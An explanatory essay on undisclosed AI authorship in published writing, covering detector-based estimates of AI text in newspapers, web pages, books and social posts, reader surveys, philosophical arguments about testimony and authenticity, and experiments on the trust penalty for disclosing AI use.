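# Undisclosed AI authorship, readers' trust, and whether disclosure labels preserve the value of AI-assisted writing

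## What counts as AI authorship, and how often is it hidden?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text on request. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on such a model, in November 2022. By mid-2026, around half of US adults said they used chatbots, and 24% said they did so daily, according to *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an essay from the US polling organisation Pew Research Center. Some of what these programs write ends up in news stories, blog posts, novels and posts on professional networks, often under a person's name and without any disclosure that a model was involved.

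*Undisclosed AI authorship* means publishing text as a person's writing when AI produced a substantial part of the wording. Some people consider this deceptive, while others think readers should judge the words on their merits, wherever they came from, and loose terms make the disagreement worse. *AI-generated text* is text whose wording a language model produced, with little or no human rewriting. *AI-assisted text* is text to which a person and a model both contributed wording, structure or editing. A *disclosure label* tells readers that AI wrote or helped write a text. An *AI detector* is software that estimates from the wording whether AI wrote a text, and its *false positive rate* is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. A *watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern that an AI system puts into its own text so that software can recognise the text later.

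### From spell-check to a single prompt

The boundary between assisted and generated text is not sharp, and neither is the one between assisted text and text that a person simply wrote. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight, in *Blink if you're human*, asks which of these things a writer can do and still call an essay human-written:

1. read the AI summary above a page of search results
2. have AI look for spelling and grammar mistakes
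3. use it as a thesaurus
4. put factual questions to it during research
5. rely on its answers, with or without checking them
6. ask it for other ways to phrase an awkward sentence
7. paste in one of those phrasings as it stands
8. ask its advice on how to organise the piece
9. have it make figures, tables or code
10. put the whole essay through it for a clean-up
11. ask it for a rough version of the next section

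The blogger dynomight admits to all of these except 7, 10 and 11. dynomight's rule is to let AI help with research but type every word by hand, never pasting text. On a scale from 0 (refusing even to look at AI search summaries) to 100 (typing one prompt and posting the output unrevised), dynomight guesses a personal score of about 10.

Hardly anyone who writes online can still be at 0. In February 2026, 60% of US adults said they read AI summaries in search results (Pew Research Center, *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*, 2026). Heavier uses are less common and harder to count. In YouGov's April 2026 US survey, *AI Usage*, 24% said they had used AI to "draft or proofread written content", which covers both item 2 and item 11.

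The items also differ in what the model contributes. A writer who pastes in a rephrased sentence uses a dozen of the model's words but perhaps none of its ideas, while one who asks factual questions and trusts the answers can use a good deal of the model's content without any of its wording. dynomight's rule is based on wording. A reader who cares mostly about who did the thinking or checked the facts would want a different rule, and might well object more to item 5 than to item 7.

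Cable, in *AI-generated content, trust and authorship*, gives a worked example from the University of Kent. Cable drafted an article by hand in a notebook, photographed the notes and had ChatGPT transcribe them verbatim. ChatGPT then suggested copy-edits, which Cable approved or refused one at a time. It also commented on the logic of the argument, and Cable revised the argument in a word processor. Where a sentence still seemed unclear, Cable asked for alternatives and pasted in any that were better. A colleague read the result. This process includes item 7, which dynomight rules out, so two thoughtful writers who are open about what they do still draw the line in different places. Cable also separates provenance (whether AI was involved) from authorship, and argues that a watermark can settle only provenance.

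Every estimate of how much AI writing there is depends on a cutoff somewhere in this range, and many combine AI-generated and AI-assisted text in one total. For its essay, Pew Research Center used a detector that scores each text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and counted every page that scored 0.2 or higher.

### The newspaper audit

The best evidence on disclosure comes from American newspapers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated. It labeled 57.3% of the flagged articles as AI-generated and 42.7% as mixed, meaning that some passages looked human and others looked like AI.

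Pangram flagged AI use in 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. The gap narrows but remains when each newspaper is weighted equally, with averages of 5.0% at the large papers and 8.5% at the rest. The team could match only about half the newspapers to circulation figures, most of which date from 2019.

At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.56% of opinion pieces from that summer and 0.71% of news articles. Occasional contributors, such as politicians, executives and scientists, wrote most of the flagged opinion pieces. Veteran columnists had rates below 0.5%. Of the flagged opinion pieces, 86.5% were mixed.

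Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper, to see whether they told readers about any AI use. Seven did. The team found no public AI policy at 186 of the 200 newspapers. dynomight guesses that people disclose AI use less than 20% of the time when they give someone else an essay that AI generated or heavily assisted, and the rate for newspapers seems even lower.

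The rate of seven disclosures in 200 articles, though, covers any detectable AI use, which is a broader category than AI authorship. For a mixed article, the detector cannot show what the model did. The total counts a reporter who used AI to smooth over two paragraphs the same as one who published a model's output whole, and many readers would not care about the two paragraphs. A reporter may also not know that a story contains AI text. In a *Calexico Chronicle* story that Pangram classed as human-written, the team noticed a quotation that looked AI-generated, which a source had probably supplied. So some of the 193 articles without a disclosure involve nothing that most people would call AI authorship, though it is unclear how many.

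The articles classified as entirely AI-generated are a more serious problem. Russell and colleagues checked 100 of them by hand and found at least one fabricated or false claim in 41, compared with 5 of 100 articles classified as human-written.

All of the rates come from one detector, Pangram. The University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed* lists four of its eight authors as affiliated with the company that makes the detector, including its chief executive, Max Spero. To check the detector without relying on the company's claims, the team ran it on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when there was almost no AI writing to find, and it flagged five (0.10%). False positives at that rate would account for almost none of the 9.1%, but could account for about one in seven of the flagged news articles at the three national papers, where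 few articles were flagged. The team also ran a second detector, GPTZero, on 500 articles that Pangram had marked as AI-generated, and the two agreed on 78.4% of them.

AI News Audit's *Updates* (2025), the project's running log, records that the team has added articles up to 12 June 2026 and re-scored the whole collection with a later version of Pangram. The 9.1% comes from the first scoring. In August 2026, Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026) reported on a month of guest columns at the same three national papers. Of 310 columns, Pangram labelled 10 as at least 80% AI and another 40 as partly AI, about 16% in all. The share a year earlier was 4.56%, but that figure included staff columnists, who hardly use AI, so some of the rise must come from leaving them out.

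### Web pages, books and social posts

Estimates for the web as a whole vary widely. Bestvater and colleagues found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from the July 2026 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, also used Common Crawl and estimated that about 24% of pages across all languages, and 32.8% of English-only pages, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

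One English figure is three times the other, even though both teams used the same free version of Pangram. Pew reported the share of pages that the detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for pages with English text, estimated how often each detector misses AI text and how often it flags human text, and corrected for both. They also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. Their correction is more careful in principle, since a detector that misses a lot of AI text will give too low a total. But it depends on a statistical model of the misses, and a gap this large is a reason to be cautious about both figures.

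Many web pages are older than ChatGPT, which lowers these totals. Pew found signs of AI authorship in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those are not a random subset. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled newly published English-language websites from the Internet Archive and found a similar share, roughly 35%, by mid-2025.

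AI text is more common on some kinds of websites than others. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other well-connected sites link to them. In the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union's site, they estimated that 11.6% of pages contained AI text. The estimate was 27.5% for the least connected sites, which are mostly those of small businesses, local organisations and individuals, and about 6% for government and university pages. None of these three studies counted labels, so they don't show how much AI text is hidden.

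In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the full text of 14,419 self-published Amazon novels through a detector. It classed more than a quarter of the text as AI in 20% of the novels, found a smaller amount in 17.1%, and found none in 62.9%. The 20% with the most AI text made up only 12.1% of sales. None of the novels disclosed whether they contained AI text, including those in which the detector found none, so buyers can't infer anything from a missing label. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a higher estimate, that more than half of the books released on Amazon in 2025 contained AI text, but cautions that such estimates depend on detectors whose accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced.

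Web totals may also include a lot of text that nobody reads. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* describes an attempt to get round this. Pangram makes a browser extension that scans posts as people scroll past them, and it analyzed about a million posts from users who agreed to share their results. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives the shares of fully AI-generated posts for April to June 2026:

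| Platform | Posts of 50–250 words | Posts over 250 words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

People who install an AI detector in their browser are an unusual group, and Pangram has a product to sell. Spero argues that the true rates are probably higher, because such people are more likely to block or mute accounts that post AI text. LinkedIn, where people write under their own names to professional contacts, has a far higher rate of AI text than Reddit, where many are anonymous.

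### What readers say they want

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that 76% of 5,023 US adults surveyed in June 2025 thought it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people had made "pictures, video and text". Russell and colleagues cite the survey as showing that 76% find this "extremely important" for text, but in Pew's table of answers 46% chose "extremely" and 30% chose "very". The question also covered images and video, so worries about fakes may have influenced some of the answers.

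YouGov's *What do the public think of AI-written articles*, a British poll from February 2026, asked only about journalism and covered different uses of AI separately. Of 2,014 adults, 91% wanted disclosure when AI writes an article with no human editor, and 80% wanted it even when there is one. Fewer wanted disclosure when AI is used to generate ideas (60%) or proofread (49%). The public distinguishes between uses roughly as dynomight's list does and wants most of them disclosed, including some that many writers would think too trivial to mention.

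Readers are much less sure that they could spot AI content themselves. In Pew's survey, 12% were extremely or very confident, 35% somewhat confident, and 53% not too or not at all confident. In the British poll, 35% thought they could spot an article at least partly written by AI. Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content*, from the same summer as Pew's survey, found 57% at least somewhat confident, compared with Pew's 47%. The two surveys offered different sets of answers, and the ten-point difference suggests that people do not hold firm views about their own skill. They have less confidence in other people's. The Daily Guardian's *Consumers demand AI transparency from brands, global study finds* reports a survey on brands' use of AI in which 58% believed they could spot AI material and 87% worried that people in general would struggle to tell real content from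 fabricated.

In *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, Pew Research Center also asked people how they would react if they found out afterwards that AI had written something. If it was a news article they had learned a lot from, 56% said they would be less confident in what they had learned. If it was a political candidate's speech they had liked, 71% said they would think less favourably of the candidate. These answers are guesses about imagined cases, and the questions don't separate two possible objections, that AI did the writing and that people found out only later.

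## Why might hidden AI authorship wrong a reader?

Someone who learns that AI wrote an article they liked may object to the use of AI or to not being told about it. Disclosure at the top of the article resolves the second objection but not the first, because it only tells readers that the article lacks what they wanted from a human author.

Many critics of hidden AI writing think the problem is that readers aren't told about it. This position is practical because people who disagree about whether AI writes well, or whether people should use it, could still agree to disclose who wrote what.

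### A false impression

Laid out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. When a text carries a person's name, readers assume that this person thought the matter through and stands behind the result.
2. Readers rely on that assumption when they decide whether to read the text, believe it or reply to it.
3. If AI produced much of the wording and nobody says so, the assumption is false.
4. It is wrong to let people rely on a false assumption that one has invited and could easily correct.
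5. So hidden AI authorship wrongs readers. The wrong lies in the false impression, and disclosure would remove it.

Premise 1 can hold even though a byline is only a name and columnists don't add that they chose the words themselves, because people convey a great deal without stating it. The philosopher Paul Grice called this *implicature*. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who wants a philosophy job and mentions only the pupil's excellent English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy. A columnist can mislead readers in the same way without writing a false sentence, so the absence of lies in a column is no defence. A writer can also cancel an implicature by adding a few words, as a disclosure label does.

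Premises 1 and 3 don't quite fit together, though, because premise 1 is about thinking and standing behind a text, while premise 3 is about wording. Cable, who drafted an article by hand and then pasted in a few of ChatGPT's sentences, did the thinking and would presumably stand behind the article. To connect the premises, a critic must claim either that readers also assume the named person chose the words, or that AI wording shows the person did little of the thinking. Readers surely assume that a poet chose the words, but fewer would assume it of a chief executive. And AI wording is poor evidence that a writer did little of the thinking when the writer, like Cable, worked out the argument beforehand.

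The conclusion also goes further than the premises, which show at most that concealment is one wrong, not the only one. Battisti (2025), in *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, gives the example of a student who secretly uses a cheat sheet in an exam. The main wrong is the unfair advantage, and using the cheat sheet openly would not make the exam fair. Whether a label removes the whole wrong of AI authorship depends on what readers wanted from the author.

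### What readers get from a person

One thing readers want is *testimony*, a statement that someone vouches for and will answer questions about. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran (2005) argues that testimony gives people a different kind of reason for belief from ordinary evidence, because the speaker takes responsibility for its truth. A review of his later book, *The Exchange of Words*, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives an example. If you watch a friend head to the fridge for another beer, you have evidence that there is beer in the fridge. If the friend tells you there is, they also become answerable to you, and you have a right to complain if there is none. On Moran's view, only the person addressed has that right, but anyone who overhears gets the same reason to believe, because they can see that the speaker has taken responsibility. This suits published writing,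 where most readers will never complain but still benefit because somebody could.

*The definition of assertion* (Marsili, 2024) divides a speaker's responsibility into two parts. People who assert something can be blamed and lose reputation if it turns out to be false. If someone reasonably asks whether it is true, they also have to defend the claim, refer the question to whoever they relied on, or take the claim back. A writer who got the claim from a chatbot can refer the question to it, but the chatbot has no reputation to lose.

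*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies similar ideas to large language models (LLMs). TsviBT wants writers to stake some reputation on what they publish, so that readers can keep track of who is reliable about what. Readers also need to trace claims to their origin. Suppose David thinks people should shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got their stories from Eve, David has only one witness, not two. AI text makes a shared origin like this hard to see. A reader may take twenty posts for twenty independent opinions when all of them are a model's summary of what people commonly say.

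Hidden AI wording takes away less of this than it seems to. A person who signs an AI-written column has still put it forward as true and can still lose face over it, so on Marsili's account they have probably asserted it. But the thinking behind it may be missing. Moran separates two kinds of sincerity: believing what you say, and having the reasons you present yourself as having. Someone who skims a model's output, finds it plausible and publishes it may believe every word and still have no reasons to give. A writer who has checked every claim has both the belief and the reasons, so the complaint about testimony applies only to unchecked text.

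Readers also look for effort. In February 2023, after a fatal shooting at Michigan State University, Vanderbilt University emailed its students about taking care of each other. A line in tiny type at the bottom credited ChatGPT. One student complained about having a computer write about community "because you can't be bothered to reflect on it yourself" (Anderson, 2026, *What if I told you the ‘AI slop’ debate was over 100 years old?*). The university apologised and opened an ethics investigation. The students wanted a sign that somebody cared, and taking the time to write the message would have been one. The message contained no facts for them to check, and they had no need to question its author.

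Effort matters as evidence of care, but that evidence can mislead in both directions. Battisti points out that some people apologise well with little effort, which doesn't make their apologies worse. Someone else might use ChatGPT because the relationship matters to them and they fear putting things badly. In public writing, effort is also evidence that a text is worth reading. A long, orderly essay used to show that its author had spent hours on the subject. Now that a single prompt can produce one, readers who don't know AI was used will overestimate the work behind it.

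Hidden AI authorship may also deprive a reader of contact with a particular person. In Battisti's main example, a couple, Jamie and Kia, have had a fight. Jamie pastes the messages into ChatGPT and sends Kia its replies, which express Jamie's intentions better than Jamie could have. Kia is persuaded and they make peace. Battisti thinks Jamie has still done something wrong, and that secrecy doesn't fully explain it, because Kia might well be unhappy even if Jamie had been open about using ChatGPT. His explanation is that some acts in a relationship count only if the right person does them. If you are bad at mowing the lawn, you can pay a gardener, but you can't pay a psychologist to comfort your partner after her sister's death, even if the psychologist would do it much better than you.

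In *AI, Authenticity, and the Chatbot between Us*, Lavazza (2025) replies that a person who writes an apology with AI, and reflects while doing it, may engage more deeply with the other person. In *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity*, Battisti (2025) accepts that parts of the relationship may benefit, but maintains that such an apology still lacks second-person authenticity.

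Battisti's argument applies only partly to published writing, because most of it is not an apology to a partner, and newspaper readers have no intimate bond with a columnist. It applies best to memoirs, personal blogs and messages of condolence. TsviBT thinks that argumentative writing also involves some contact between writer and reader. On this view, a clumsy sentence from someone struggling towards an idea can be more useful than a smooth one, because the reader can see how the writer is thinking and may work out what they meant.

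### No mind, or someone else's words?

TsviBT's central claim is that no thinking of the relevant kind lies behind AI text, which is a stronger claim than any in the argument about bylines. On this view, a model's sentence is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason", and a reader who tries to engage with it is engaging with nothing. Robbins and Blundell (2025) go further in *Losing Our Voice?*, arguing that communication expresses somebody's desires, emotions or views, and that AI has none. They conclude that calling its output communication is a category mistake, which no improvement in the technology will correct. If they are right, labelling AI text does not turn it into communication.

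Several commenters on TsviBT's essay rejected the claim. One thought that interacting with the models was enough to contradict it. Another described GPT-5 writing code and correcting its own mistakes while working on a science problem, and asked why that was not an investigation. TsviBT answered that models may well have whatever mental states a person needs for grammar, or for knowing that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq, but lack the deeper processes by which people come up with new concepts. That answer depends on the limits of 2025 models, so it weakens as models do more original research. Robbins and Blundell's version of the claim doesn't depend on models' abilities, but it assumes that a machine cannot have views or desires, which many philosophers of mind would dispute.

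The essay and the comments under it also contain a more modest claim, that the text is not the testimony of *the person who publishes it*. This claim holds even if a model has beliefs, reasons carefully and writes better than most columnists. A columnist who published the model's work under their own name would then be passing off another mind's testimony, much like a student who copies from a clever friend, and a reader who wrote in with a question about the column would reach someone who didn't write it.

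The argument about bylines requires only the modest claim, which has an exception. People can make words their own by checking them, agreeing with them and being ready to defend them. Several of the usual objections start from this exception.

### Identical texts, ghostwriters and endorsed sentences

TsviBT argues that how people should interpret a text, and how they should deal with its author, depends on the process that produced it. Hidden AI authorship could therefore wrong readers even if the same words, written by a person, would have the same effect on them. Suppose two people publish identical text, but one wrote it and the other had a model generate it. The person who wrote it can say what they considered and rejected, and the other may not be able to.

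One commenter compares two hypothetical posts. The first is a 2,000-digit number that disproves a famous conjecture, and the second collects first-person accounts of human rights abuses from interviews with Vietnam veterans. If both turn out to be AI output, the number keeps its value because anyone can check it, but the interviews become worthless. In both cases, it makes no difference whether readers could have detected the AI. The objection therefore holds only for texts that readers can verify for themselves, and they have to take most texts on trust.

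A second objection is that people have long tolerated human ghostwriters. Anderson traces the word to a 1908 newspaper story about a writer who earned $5,000 for helping a society woman with her book. But the tolerance has always been uneasy. When the actor Millie Bobby Brown published a novel in 2023 that she had written with a ghostwriter, one critic told her on social media that she should be ashamed. In the late nineteenth century, a judge heard a case about a sculptor accused of taking credit for an assistant's work. He held that an artist could honestly accept some mechanical help, but that beyond a certain point it became dishonest. He had the sculptor make a bust on the spot to prove his skill.

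Ghostwriters also differ from chatbots in ways that matter for testimony. Books usually name them somewhere, if only as a friend in the acknowledgements. They sign contracts guaranteeing that the work is original, and people blame them for errors, as the US politician Kristi Noem did over her memoir's claim that she had met Kim Jong Un. A commenter on TsviBT's essay thought that undisclosed ghostwriting is bad manners for much the same reasons as undisclosed AI writing, and that it never became a problem only because ghostwriters cost so much more.

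Whether ghostwriting deceives readers depends on what they expect. In *What Do Blog Readers Think?*, Gallicano, Cho and Bivins tested this with 1,518 US readers of corporate, political and nonprofit blogs. They asked about blogs that a communications professional writes in the name of an executive or politician, who supplies the ideas and edits every post. They applied a theory from the ethics of photo editing, which holds that altering a picture is acceptable if reasonable viewers can see the change or would expect it from the context. Otherwise, the publisher must disclose the change unless it is trivial, as correcting an executive's commas would be. Most readers of corporate and political blogs expected ghostwriting, so the team concluded that it did not deceive them. Too few readers of nonprofit blogs expected it, so the team judged it unethical there.

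This fits the argument about bylines well, since the same practice deceives one audience and not another. The argument fits less well with the finding that many readers of corporate and political blogs objected to ghostwriting, even though readers there mostly expected it. So many objected that Gallicano and colleagues advised against ghostwriting as a way to build relationships. Some of those readers evidently minded something other than being fooled. In a study described in the University of Florida's *Employee Perceptions of CEO Ghost Posting*, however, most employees believed that ghostwritten posts by chief executives were common, and they accepted them when the company clearly disclosed the practice but were less tolerant when it did not.

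Perhaps the most serious objection is that a writer may read every sentence a model produces, agree with all of it and take full responsibility for it. On Moran's and Marsili's accounts, it is hard to see what would be missing. The discussion of TsviBT's essay includes a real case. A writer said that he had generated a prominent LessWrong post with Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, and substantially edited the output. A commenter worried about the post's first-person passages, including a memory of being online unsupervised as a teenager. The writer then published his draft from before the AI rewrite, and it contained those passages word for word. The rewrite had preserved his testimony, but readers could know that only because he showed them the draft.

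TsviBT replies that if AI text contains something surprising that you haven't investigated, you don't know enough to post it, and if you have investigated it, you could write something better yourself. TsviBT also sees no reason to post text with nothing surprising in it. The claim that you could write something better is doubtful, because many people who know a subject well write badly or are working in a second language. TsviBT also concedes that the objection weakens as the writer changes more of the text. A better reply is that agreeing with a sentence is much easier than writing one. Someone who reads an AI draft uncritically will accept an approximate word without deciding what they mean, which they would have had to do to choose the word themselves.

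Some readers only want information, such as how to descale a kettle, and don't need a relationship with the author. Moran's reviewer defends a view on which a speaker's words can simply be evidence, good or bad depending on the case. Someone who reads that way might be as happy with a reliable model as with a reliable human. But they would still have to know which they were reading, because models and humans make different mistakes, and a human byline on a model's text would lead them to watch for the wrong ones.

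The last objection is that expectations are changing. Pangram already classes a large share of long LinkedIn posts as fully AI-generated. If readers come to assume that AI wrote most of what they see, premise 1 stops being true and nobody is deceived. This would work if everyone expected AI in the same places, but for now readers who know that many posts are AI-generated still can't tell which ones. People may also expect others to do something without agreeing that they are entitled to do it. Travellers who expect pickpockets at a station have still been robbed when one takes their wallet. In YouGov's British poll, most people wanted disclosure even when a human edits an AI-written article, which suggests that readers still feel entitled to be told.

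### What a label would leave in place

Some critics think that AI wording does harm even when everyone knows about it, mainly because writing is a way of thinking. A person turning an outline into paragraphs discovers that two points don't connect, or that a claim needs evidence they don't have. A model given the same outline is likely to write a smooth transition, so the writer never notices the problem. TsviBT compares publishing AI text to generating a video of your AI lookalike exercising, which does nothing for your fitness.

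If a writer uses AI to skip the thinking and the text is worse as a result, a label doesn't fix either problem. It is less clear that the reader has been wronged, since anyone who sees an honest label can choose not to read the text. Critics have a stronger case when they argue that AI assistance changes what a text conveys about its author in ways the author doesn't intend or notice.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran a large set of experiments on this in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In the main one, 1,501 UK adults each considered three political propositions, such as making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory in the country. For each proposition, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o)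 then wrote its own paragraph from either their rating, their bullet points or their paragraph. Participants had to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

Participants changed the model's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were small. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better.

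Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs without knowing who had written them or that AI might be involved. The team left out cases where the writer had preferred their own version, so the ratings cover AI text that its supposed author was content with. These are some of the differences between the AI-assisted paragraphs and the same writers' own:

| How the text or writer seemed | Change with AI, on a 100-point scale |
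| --- | --- |
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Extreme in their political opinion | +4.5 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

With AI, the odds that readers placed a writer in a higher education bracket rose about fivefold, and the odds that they took the writer for a native English speaker rose about fourfold. AI also made the writers seem more alike. Those whose own paragraphs sounded least confident gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained 2.6. The changes were largest when the model had only a numerical rating to work from, averaging 10.5 points across 20 scales. They still averaged 4.8 points when the model was asked to rewrite the writer's full paragraph.

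Writers were glad to seem clearer and better informed, but most did not want to seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, Röttger and colleagues warned some of them that AI tends to have such effects, but the warning changed neither how often they edited nor how often they preferred the AI text. In another follow-up, telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not reliably help. The team had more success when it generated several versions and used software trained on the readers' ratings to pick the least distorting one. That cut the shift towards extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers then preferred the AI text in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. Readers seem to associate confidence with extremity, and writers like to sound confident.

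The distortions also affected what readers did. In a game with real money, 802 readers each decided how much of 20 pence to give a paragraph's author, who would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. Readers gave AI-assisted writers 1.56 pence more on average. The difference was 0.58 pence when AI had changed the impression of the writer only a little, and 2.49 pence when AI had changed that impression a lot. In a persuasion test with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted opinions by 1.41 points more than human ones, but this advantage disappeared when the distortion was small.

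"Distortion" here means a difference from the impression the writer's own paragraph gave, which is not always accurate. A well-educated person who writes badly, for example, may come across more accurately with AI. The writers also had little at stake, and people writing to colleagues under their own names would probably edit more. The results still weaken the objection from endorsement, because readers came away with a different picture of these writers even though the writers had approved the text and often thought it represented them better.

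The experiments don't show whether a label would have helped, because the team never told readers about the AI. A label might have stopped readers from crediting the writer with the model's fluency, but they still could not have learned from it how confident the writer really was. A reader who knows that AI was involved doesn't know to subtract 7.8 points of confidence, particularly when the right correction is 18 points for one writer and almost nothing for another.

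### What to expect if concealment is the whole harm

If concealment is the only thing wrong with AI authorship, honest disclosure should do writers little harm. The *disclosure penalty* is the fall in readers' trust or ratings when they learn from a label that the same text involves AI. A large penalty for writers who were open from the start would mean that readers mind something besides deception. Trust in the writer tests this better than enjoyment of the text, because a reader who wanted to hear from a person may lose interest in a labelled essay and still think the writer did nothing wrong.

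AI use can come to light through disclosure by the author or through *exposure* by someone else. Exposure should reduce readers' trust much more, because only the exposed writer has misled anybody. If both reduce trust about equally, readers are reacting to the AI use rather than to being misled.

The loss is also likely to be greatest where readers most expect a human author. It would probably be greater for a memoir or first-person opinion piece than for a product description, and greater for a nonprofit director's blog than for a corporate one.

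The rival views lead to different expectations. If AI wording is bad in itself, readers should like the text less even when they don't know AI was involved. Röttger and colleagues found the opposite for short political paragraphs by mid-2025 models, although readers can't mark a text down for errors they don't notice. If Battisti is right that people must do some acts themselves, disclosure should help very little in the most personal cases. Vanderbilt's email gives this only limited support. Students were offended even though the university disclosed its use of AI, but the disclosure came in tiny type at the end, after they had read the message as sincere, so a fairer test would put the label first.

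## Is hiding AI use worse than using it?

Experiments published since 2025 help show whether all the harm of AI authorship comes from concealing it. Researchers have measured how people judge AI users who disclose their use, say nothing about it, lie about it or are found out. They have mostly done this in separate studies with different tasks and scales, so it is easier to establish how people rank these users than how large the differences between them are.

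### The cost of admitting it

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants judged someone who either disclosed using AI for a piece of work or did not. The tasks ranged from routine emails and application letters to tax-refund estimates and graphic design, according to *I Use AI at Work*, a summary the pair wrote for EGADE, a Mexican business school. Participants included students, members of the public, legal analysts, and hiring managers. In all 13 experiments, they put less trust in people who disclosed AI use.

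*Is This Book AI-Generated?* puts the number of participants in Schilke and Reimann's work at more than 3,000. That is probably an undercount, since the researchers themselves give more than 5,000 in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025).

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he or she had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

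In the grading experiment, students trusted the professor less for using AI than for using a teaching assistant, according to Glessmer (2025), who discusses the paper on her teaching blog. A professor who uses an assistant has also delegated some of the work and admitted it, so delegation alone can't explain the loss of trust. Doubts about how well AI does the job can't explain it either, because Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted a human who used AI even less than an AI system doing the same task by itself.

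People in these experiments who heard nothing about AI presumably assumed that a person had done the work, and they had no reason to think anyone was hiding anything. The penalty is the difference between how people judge work under that assumption and how they judge it when told that AI was used. The experiments therefore show that staying silent about AI use avoids the penalty as long as nobody finds out, but they don't show that people approve of the silence.

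Schilke and Reimann also tried gentler disclosures, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed the output. Trust fell every time, and calling AI "just a tool" did not prevent the loss. The proofreading result is surprising, because in YouGov's British poll only about half the public wanted to know about AI proofreading in news articles. Perhaps people don't believe the claim, and suspect that anyone who mentions AI used it for more than they admit.

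The last five experiments, Studies 9 to 13, tested whether the penalty for disclosing AI use held under other conditions. It appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and even when the people judging already knew that AI was involved. That last result is hard to reconcile with the view that honesty is what counts, because someone who keeps quiet about AI use that everybody knows about should look evasive and do worse than someone who admits it. People who liked technology or thought AI accurate imposed a smaller penalty. Familiarity with AI and frequent use of it made no detectable difference, so many people seem to penalize others for something they do themselves.

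Trust fell further when a third party revealed the AI use, for example after running an AI detector, than when the user admitted it. Schilke calls such exposure "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". This fits the idea that people resent deception, but someone who reports a colleague's AI use also implies that it was worth reporting. A cleaner test would include a third party who mentions AI use that the person had never hidden.

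### Why the truth costs trust

Schilke and Reimann explain the loss of trust in terms of *legitimacy*, the sense that someone is behaving properly for their setting. People expect a human to do the work, and disclosure draws their attention to the fact that one didn't do all of it. Studies 6 to 8 supported this account. Glessmer notes that people lose much more trust by breaking the rules than they gain by keeping them. Someone who discloses AI use may well gain some trust for being honest, but loses more for having used AI.

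A follow-up, Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), divides legitimacy into how typical someone's conduct seems, how committed they seem to the job, and how authentic they seem. The researchers first asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who says she has started using ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Seventy-six had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate. In their written explanations, some called it unusual, some said she was neglecting her job, and some called it insincere.

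The answers matched the three-part theory partly because of how the questions were worded. One question defined moral legitimacy partly as being sincere and then asked how the acquaintance had violated it, so people could be expected to write about sincerity. ChatGPT scored the answers, and the researchers checked the scores. The 54 people who had no concerns may be the more interesting group, but the researchers did not ask for their reasons. Averages like the 16% for the professor could easily combine people who mind a great deal with people who don't mind at all.

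In the second study, ninety-four people imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed one of their colleagues. Half also saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the rest saw only a loading wheel. Average trust in the director was 2.81 without the disclosure and 2.38 with it, a difference of just under half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings spread). A dismissal letter is a harsh test, since anyone being dismissed would want a human to have thought about it.

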